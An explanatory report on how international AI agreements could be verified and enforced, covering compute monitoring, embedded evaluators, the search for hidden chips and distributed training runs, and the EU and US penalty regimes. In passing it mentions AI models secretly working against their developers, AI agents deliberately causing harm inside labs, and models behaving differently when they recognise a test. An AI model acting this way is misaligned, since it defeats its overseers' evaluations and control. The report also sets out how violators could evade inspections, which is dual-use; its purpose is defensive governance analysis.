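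Snapshots cover only the chips that make them, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find one.

Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems. Inspectors can measure how much power the chips draw and compare it with what the declared work should need. A secret run would either push power use above that level or make the declared work look unusually slow. A site with 100,000 chips provides 3 million chip-days in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use 3.9 percent of them. Measurements with a 4 percent error could miss that run, and would almost certainly miss it if it were spread over a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the entire site for nearly four months, so an error of that size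 could not hide it.

Network taps record a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the declared work. Taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the company shares the key. Recording everything that passes between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects them. Taps and sensors could themselves contain spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can examine and physical limits on what the devices can transmit.

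### Testing the declaration against records

A snapshot proves that a chip held certain weights but doesn't show how the company produced them. Shavit would require the company to keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order the company used it, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could rerun the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original.

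Inspectors can check a training run by rerunning short segments of it. They take one saved copy of the model, train it on the next batches of data in the developer's transcript, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. The two won't match exactly, because small hardware errors accumulate. Inspectors therefore have to allow enough difference to avoid accusing honest companies, but allowing too much makes faking easier.

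If a company has faked 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments, rerunning 20 random segments gives about a 64 percent chance of picking at least one fake. Rerunning 45 gives about a 90 percent chance and takes 4.5 percent of the original computation. This assumes that a fake segment fails when inspectors rerun it, which nobody can yet guarantee. Researchers have already defeated earlier versions of the method, which were designed to settle who owns a model. A company hiding a violation is harder to catch because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the fake than on the original run.

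Inspectors can make a company commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't know which weights a snapshot will capture. This works less well when a model generates its own training data as it learns. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a company preparing a false transcript doesn't know every test the transcript must pass.

The company won't want to hand its transcript to inspectors who might leak it. Shavit proposes a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company loads the transcript there, the inspectors run their programs on it, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. The same cluster can test whether the finished model breaks a rule, for example by scoring above a permitted level of some capability.

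### Interviewing staff

Interviews with employees may reveal a violation that no sensor detects, because employees might contradict one another or the declaration. Employees can agree on a lie beforehand, but they then have to tell it consistently. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to agreed topics to protect trade secrets. They don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

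A whistleblower channel lets employees report violations. Under the proposal, staff could confidentially read some of their employer's claims, since they can't report a false statement they have never seen. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer or government to silence staff. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage reports.

These methods work best when many people know about the violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper 529 and Google's Gemini paper 1,254. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of revealing the violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 94 percent with 287 people and about 10 percent with ten. A violator would therefore keep the team small. Even if AI systems take over research, Baker and colleagues expect that companies will still need some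 people, such as those who build and maintain data centers.

### Reporting a finding

Many findings will be ambiguous at first. Power use may be slightly too high, or a rerun segment may fall just outside the permitted difference. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific discrepancy, demand more intrusive checks, require the company to pause a cluster, and finally seek partial penalties. Each stage uses up part of the response window, so an agreement should set a deadline for each one.

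Inspectors must also establish who is responsible. If a customer uses rented chips to break the rule, the cloud provider may have helped or may have known nothing. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably have noticed, and failing to report would count as evidence of complicity. The inspectors' job ends when they report their findings. The IAEA likewise refers apparent violations to governments, which decide what to do about them.

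### Why inspectors combine checks

Suppose three checks each have a 40 percent chance of exposing the same violation. If the checks are independent, the violator escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the combined chance of detection is 78 percent. If there are no false alarms, the sanction must be at least 2.5 times the violator's gain to deter the violation with one check, but only 1.28 times with all three.

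This is the reasoning behind the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, could address all four ways of cheating by itself. The layers also have different weaknesses, so one can still work when another fails. Employees can still report a violation if a chip's design is flawed, and a secret run uses just as much power if loyal staff don't report it.

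The layers are only "largely independent", because the last three (interviews, whistleblower channels and informants) all depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the violator's team is so small and loyal that all three fail. If each method still catches 40 percent of violations overall, it must catch 53 percent when the team is not like this. The combined probability of detection is then 67 percent, compared with 78 percent if the three were independent. If the chance of such a team is 50 percent, the combined probability falls to 50 percent, and the second and third methods together add only ten percentage points to the first. A regulator choosing a third check should therefore ask what would defeat the first two, and may do better with a weaker check that fails for different reasons.

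Baker and colleagues expect checks on people to strengthen the technical checks. A state that wants to disable the security features of its chips needs engineers to find a flaw or alter the design, and any of them might reveal the plan.

More checks produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5 percent of honest companies, at least one check will flag 14 percent of them. Requiring two of the three to flag a company cuts false alarms to 0.7 percent but also cuts detection from 78 to 35 percent. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm start an investigation and to require more evidence for a sanction.

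### What works today

| Technique | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place and intact | What the chips compute | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Any violation that staff know about | Violations by a small, loyal team | Usable with little preparation, but reliability is unclear |
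| Power sensors | Large amounts of unexplained work | Small or slow runs | Need better analysis and possibly millions of devices |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypted or untapped traffic | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Partial re-running | Whether records reproduce the declared model | Well-made fakes | Unsolved research problem |
| Snapshots and other features on the chip | Which models a chip worked on | Work on exempt, older or hacked chips | Current chips probably not secure enough against states |

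Baker and colleagues warn that violators could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but they don't say how long that will take. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. They were more optimistic about one version of a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and records the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can work with. They thought engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

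Securing the chip itself is harder. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be robust. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Less demanding uses of on-chip security are closer to being ready. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic in which a chip feature called Confidential Computing let the institute test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

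Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement next year could use inspectors, cameras and interviews, but it would have to accept more intrusion and less certainty.

### Settings that hardware cannot reveal

Hardware checks can help establish which model a company trained, but not whether its safety tests were any good, how its staff use an unreleased model, or whether a manager ignored a warning. To find these things out, outsiders have to read documents, question employees and examine the models. Some of this now happens through voluntary audits.

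In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the risks of AI automating AI research (METR 2026). METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Monitoring a data center's power use could not have revealed this flaw. However, the report's conclusion may still be true, and the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published and had only partly shared with METR.

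METR had broader access for a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let it test internal models and examine non-public evidence. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

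### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

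The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, is stronger. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported. Unlike METR, however, bank regulators don't need an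 invitation from the company they inspect.

METR was the only evaluator with this level of access in October. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings, ITPro reported.

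Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction on publishing what employees say weakens interviews as a separate check, because an employee's account of a violation may go unpublished when there is no other evidence for it.

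In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms support this reading, since OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access its assessment needs, whereas METR's access at Anthropic resembles a whole team's. Still, two months after the pledges, both companies had agreed to let outsiders examine unreleased models or internal systems and publish conclusions that the companies might dislike.

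Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. A developer planning to break a rule could offer narrower access next time. A regulator that wants to rely on embedded evaluators should therefore require access that the developer can't withdraw, and pay the evaluators from a source the developer doesn't control.

### How long a dangerous capability goes unnoticed

Some rules apply only once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon, so evaluators have to notice when a model crosses that threshold. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the delay before evaluators notice. They rate danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and put the threshold at 5. AI systems advance by one point per step. Evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and they estimate a system's danger as the highest level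 that any test detects.

The delay depends on how sensitive the tests are just above the threshold. If tests detect danger at a constant rate of k per point of capability, the chance that a model gets d points past the threshold without evaluators noticing is exp(−kd). This is the earlier formula for delayed findings, with capability in place of time. The average delay is 0.5 steps when k is 2 and 1.5 steps when k is 0.5. In the second case, evaluators have just under a 10 percent chance of never noticing the crossing.

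In the simplest version of the model, sensitivity rises in proportion to the resources evaluators use. If tests for severe dangers take four times as much work to build as tests for mild ones, the same resources provide a quarter of the sensitivity, and the delay triples from 0.5 to 1.5 steps. If a step takes three months, the delay is four and a half months, longer than the three-month response window in the earlier example.

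Evaluators can also run out of sufficiently hard tests. If a lack of money to build harder tests causes sensitivity to fall to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40 percent for the weaker set of tests and about 10 percent for the stronger one. If the threshold lies well inside that range, the chance exceeds 80 percent for both.

If evaluators spend their whole budget on the hardest tests, so that sensitivity is low up to level 6 and high above it, they will probably miss a model that has just passed level 5, and the average delay grows by about one step. They also learn little about how fast danger is rising before the threshold, so the crossing may surprise them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers.

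The model's numbers are invented and it does not include false alarms, so it is most useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget. Faster progress makes the problem worse because evaluators have less time to build tests for the next level. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes the tests less sensitive than evaluators believe. A developer facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a mistake, so the response comes late even though the test worked.

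If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, an evaluator who sees only the released product starts at least three months late. Evaluators embedded in the company could shorten this delay by testing unfinished versions.

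## Finding chips and projects that have been hidden

If inspectors watch only declared data centers, violators have a reason to work elsewhere. Better checks at declared sites don't deter a violator who has already moved, so deterrence depends on how much it costs to stay hidden. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 1, the sanction is 5, and only 10 percent of violations at hidden sites are detected. The expected sanction is then 0.5, so violating is unprofitable only if hiding costs at least another 0.5.

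Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided the work of enforcing them into three tasks:

- stop anyone from misusing monitored chips
- make sure that every new chip enters the monitoring system
- find the existing chips that are outside it

Of the 34 kinds of measure in the paper, 15 concern monitored chips, 11 new chips and only eight hidden ones. According to the paper, the search for hidden chips will probably fail first as the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks.

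### Why known chips are easier to control

If inspectors can't establish what a data center's monitored chips are doing, its operator can cut the power, and the inspectors can verify that it stays off. This crude remedy for misuse works however low the compute threshold is, although a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more companies are able to break the rule.

Inspectors can track new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips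 is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

Chip smuggling shows how much can escape under a weaker system. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

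Prosecutors and journalists had alleged diversions totaling almost 300,000 chips. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips are discovered, with a median of 25 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the 25 percent is an informed guess. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, gave a similar total, which makes the guess more credible.

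Two alleged cases account for about nine tenths of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing import records with a physical count can reveal that chips are missing, though not where they went. Large cases may dominate the list because they are easier to notice. Small ones also leave records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

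### Tracing existing chips to their owners

If every new chip enters the monitoring system, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. They can start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

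Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centers, but the ones it has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips. A broader search would find more, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners can show inspectors all their chips. If a company's records list 100,000 chips but its declared sites hold only 80,000, it may be hiding the other 20,000, even though investigators have traced them to the company.

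### What satellites and power records reveal

Investigators can also look for the buildings that house AI chips. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. The table shows how these signs become less noticeable as a site gets smaller. The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of full speed.

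| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power use | Visible cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 8 years |

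A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A program that looks for data centers in satellite images detected every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

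Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They caution that the figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site investigators could find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

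Power records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centers use electricity steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. A hidden site using 0.1 MW would resemble millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. If a search program wrongly flagged 1 percent of two million such businesses, inspectors would have to visit 20,000 innocent ones.

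Requiring a second, independent warning sign with the same error rate would cut those 20,000 to 200, but inspectors would miss more hidden sites. The signs also require different kinds of access. A government can photograph a rival's territory by satellite without permission, but it needs access to the rival's airspace to send aircraft, and it needs help from local utilities to read power records. Those records don't cover sites that generate their own electricity.

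Estimates are worse for sites that someone deliberately hides. Koopmanschap and Barten say that investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They stress that the range is very uncertain, because researchers have studied concealment much less than ordinary data centers.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, which leaves investigators little time to find the site once the run has begun. They have a better chance during construction, which takes longer and happens before the violator has gained anything.

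### Falling compute needs

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, so investigators have to find smaller sites. At the rates Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take only 1,000 after 7 to 25 months, and a site that size would have cooling units like a hotel's.

Lowering the legal threshold keeps the dangerous models covered by the rule but does not make smaller sites visible. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". On today's evidence, satellite detection reaches that point at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement could delay this by slowing research on algorithms, but Koopmanschap and Barten did not study by how much.

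### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites only occasionally combine their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that training spread across sites is harder to detect and to shut down.

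The problem affects even the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs that use only sites below the registration limit and estimated the hardware cost of runs that pass three legal thresholds.

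| Threshold | Where it comes from | Estimated cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's proposed agreement | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's 2025 law on advanced AI | $3.8 billion |

The lowest threshold is by far the cheapest to pass in secret. A private company would struggle to hide purchases worth billions of dollars, but many organizations could afford $1.6 million. This problem will therefore grow if an agreement keeps lowering its threshold as algorithms improve.

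Each site would be much smaller than the 100-chip container in the earlier table, so it would not stand out in satellite images or power records. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because encryption hides the content and the volume is no greater than an ordinary household connection can carry. Even if inspectors found one site, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network, since the owner could say it was a small, legal cluster.

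The threat is smaller than the costs suggest, because the models would be worse than their training compute implies. Small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that the largest run in the table would produce a model about as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a third of the compute he cites for OpenAI's GPT-5, so it doesn't support his conclusion that such networks could match current frontier models. He argues that this adjustment for efficiency is too harsh on models trained for moderately longer than is ideal, but this model would be trained for far longer than that.

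The estimates also go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman took his main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times that number. He considers it a robust finding that distributed runs can pass the thresholds, but says the exact figures above 10²⁶ are very uncertain.

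### What MIRI proposes in response

MIRI's registration rule had counted only a cluster's computing speed. Rahman found that this left out clusters with unusually large memory, which are the most useful for distributed training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extended the rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations fall well below this limit.

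The institute said in April that the change would nearly double the cost of secret training and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper the following month also estimated five times as many sites, but put the added cost of a 10²⁵ run at about 50 percent. That would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million, which would hardly deter a developer that expects the lead to be worth billions.

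The extra sites matter more, because each one needs equipment, a location and someone to maintain it. Suppose 35 people know about a network, one for each site, and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is about 30 percent, and it rises to 83 percent with five times as many sites and people. MIRI went further in April, calling it impossible to keep every site secret because a network would need tens of thousands of them. Rahman's later figures undermine this argument because they are lower, ranging from a few dozen sites for a run of 10²⁵ operations to fewer than 5,000 for one of 10²⁶.

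MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and an early effort to gather existing chips into monitored sites. Rahman adds a register of chips that can prove where they are, though many chips already in use lack the necessary features. The register would be especially useful here because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total. He rates the register and whistleblowers as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but rates nothing above "medium" against a state.

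Investigators are also more likely to find a hidden network the longer it operates. If they have a 5 percent chance of discovering it in any month, they have about a 26 percent chance of finding it within six months and a 70 percent chance within two years. A violator can shorten the run by using more chips at more sites, but a larger network is easier to notice.

### Data centers under the sea

Seawater could both hide a large data center and cool it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that the state could supply enough power and cooling, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work about once every three hours.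 At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour, and many repairs require someone to replace or clean a part by hand.

A finished site would be hard to find. In most coastal waters, natural changes in temperature would mask its heat. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and the sound they picked up could instead come from a wind farm or a pumping station.

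Such a site would be easier to discover during construction or maintenance. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and satellites can spot vessels that stop doing so. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure-resistant hulls. These methods would miss a site completed before monitoring began, although later visits by repair ships might still reveal it.

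Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a data center under the sea is possible but much harder than hiding one underground or in an ordinary industrial building. A government with limited resources should therefore put more effort into searching on land.

### Whether a small hidden project matters

Some supporters of international agreements accept that inspectors will miss some chips. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay outside the monitoring system, and hopes this would be too few to matter. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China monitor each other's data centers and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world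 has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research and development.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a blogger who contributed to the plan, says investigators would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that even if China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

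Half a million chips are still enough to break almost any rule. At 40 percent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 14 hours. The argument is that the secret project would gain little by breaking the rule because it would stay far behind the legal projects. In the deterrence condition, the gain from cheating, g, would then be small even if the detection probability, p, were low.

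This argument applies better to Plan A than to MIRI's agreement. Plan A lets legal AI keep advancing under supervision, so a hidden project has to catch up with systems that keep improving. MIRI's agreement would stop training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that a hidden site with only 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass in three days. Under a strict pause, even a small hidden project could take the lead. But if Plan A collapsed, developers could quickly use its enormous legal data centers to resume the race.

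Hidden chips wear out, as MIRI's governance team points out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. If a tenth of the chips failed in a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given task to a third, the remaining chips could do work that would have taken 2.7 times the original number at the start of the year.

Much therefore depends on whether new algorithms reach the hidden project. In the scenario, it has 1/200 as many chips as the legal projects use for research and development. If every improvement leaks and the compute needed falls threefold each year, the hidden project could do what the legal projects could do at the start after 4.8 years. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, this takes 2.3 years. It would take at least a decade only if the improvements that reach the project reduce the compute it needs by a factor of no more than about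 1.7 a year. The AI Futures Project's decade is instead the time needed to gain a decisive advantage, so these figures test only how sensitive its answer is to leaks.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on adding chips to make legal AI more capable and strictly limits new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak. Monitoring may make leaks more likely if inspectors have to read developers' code.

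Preventing leaks would not be enough if the hidden project could make the same discoveries itself. About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied took no more computation than the scenario's hidden project could perform in about five seconds. Its progress on such ideas would depend mostly on how many skilled researchers it could secretly recruit. This supports the position in MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers that lasting control over AI capabilities requires restricting research as well as chips.

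A hidden project could be dangerous even if leaked algorithms never put it ahead. A system that can help make a biological weapon, or that its developers can't control, may cause a catastrophe even when better systems exist elsewhere. Legal projects might use their stronger AI to defend against it, but they would need a defense that works against every such danger, and the argument from relative size doesn't show that they would have one.

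The reply also holds only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals that don't trust each other can no longer make a reliable agreement, because anyone could hide a few computers. Plan A aims to finish its work on making AI safe before then.

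## Sanctions in force and their record so far

By December 2026, the European Union and California both had laws that let them penalize developers of the most advanced AI models for neglecting safety, but neither had announced a fine under these laws. The largest EU fine for a big company would be about a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation, but both governments depend heavily on developers to report their own failures.

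### The rules compared

| Rule | Main duties | How the enforcer learns of a breach | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Developer's reports, requests for information, complaints, whistleblowers, the Commission's own evaluations (Article 92) | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101); restriction or withdrawal of the model (Article 93) | European Commission, through its AI Office |
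| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, make no misleading statements | Developer's reports, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Developer's reports | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general |
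| White House Accord | Keep internal controls, work with an outside auditor | The auditor | None | None |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them began the same day. The Commission can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, according to its official summary, *Article 101*. These include giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a measure the Commission requests under Article 93 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

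SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so a violation goes unpunished if that office decides not to act. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

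New York and Illinois have followed the same model of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Illinois's SB 315 will also require audits from 2028. Audits could correct the main weakness of the other state laws, which rely on the company that committed a violation, or one of its employees, to report it to the attorney general.

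The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is a self-described "joint commitment" and "statement of principles", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CBS News also notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. The federal government has therefore promoted a pledge without penalties while opposing state laws that carry penalties.

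### What a capped fine can deter

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and can gain €3 billion by breaking the EU's rules. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €1.2 billion. The developer would keep €1.8 billion even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum, so the fine alone can't deter the breach.

Uncertain detection weakens the fine further. If the Commission catches one violator in five, the expected fine is €240 million, and any breach worth more than that is profitable. A fine at the cap would deter a gain of €3 billion only if the developer's turnover were at least €100 billion with certain detection, or €200 billion with a 50 percent chance of detection.

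The cap also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favors companies that grow quickly. If the developer's turnover was only €20 billion last year, the largest fine this year is €600 million. The Commission could wait a year for the cap to double, but by then the developer may have secured its lead.

California's limit under SB 53 is far lower, at $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $3 billion from a breach would have to be fined for 3,000 separate violations before the penalties matched the gain. The law can still be useful if a public finding of fault leads customers or staff to leave, but the state doesn't control the size of that loss. Raising the maximum back to $10 million would make little difference to a company of this size.

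### Whether a regulator would close the market

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the developer in the example earns €4 billion a year in profit from selling the model in the EU. Having to withdraw it for a year would bring the developer's total loss to €5.2 billion, more than the €3 billion it gained.

The developer will also consider how likely the Commission is to order a withdrawal after finding a breach. The table assumes that the Commission always imposes the full fine.

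| Chance of a withdrawal order after a finding | Expected loss after a finding | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1.2 billion | No probability is enough |
| 25 percent | €2.2 billion | No probability is enough |
| 50 percent | €3.2 billion | 94 percent |
| 75 percent | €4.2 billion | 71 percent |
| 100 percent | €5.2 billion | 58 percent |

The threat of withdrawal therefore deters this developer only if the Commission is fairly likely to carry it out, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. European hospitals, banks and software companies would lose a product they had built into their work. The American government, which has resisted attempts to slow AI development, might retaliate. And a developer that ignored the request would face another fine under the same 3 percent cap.

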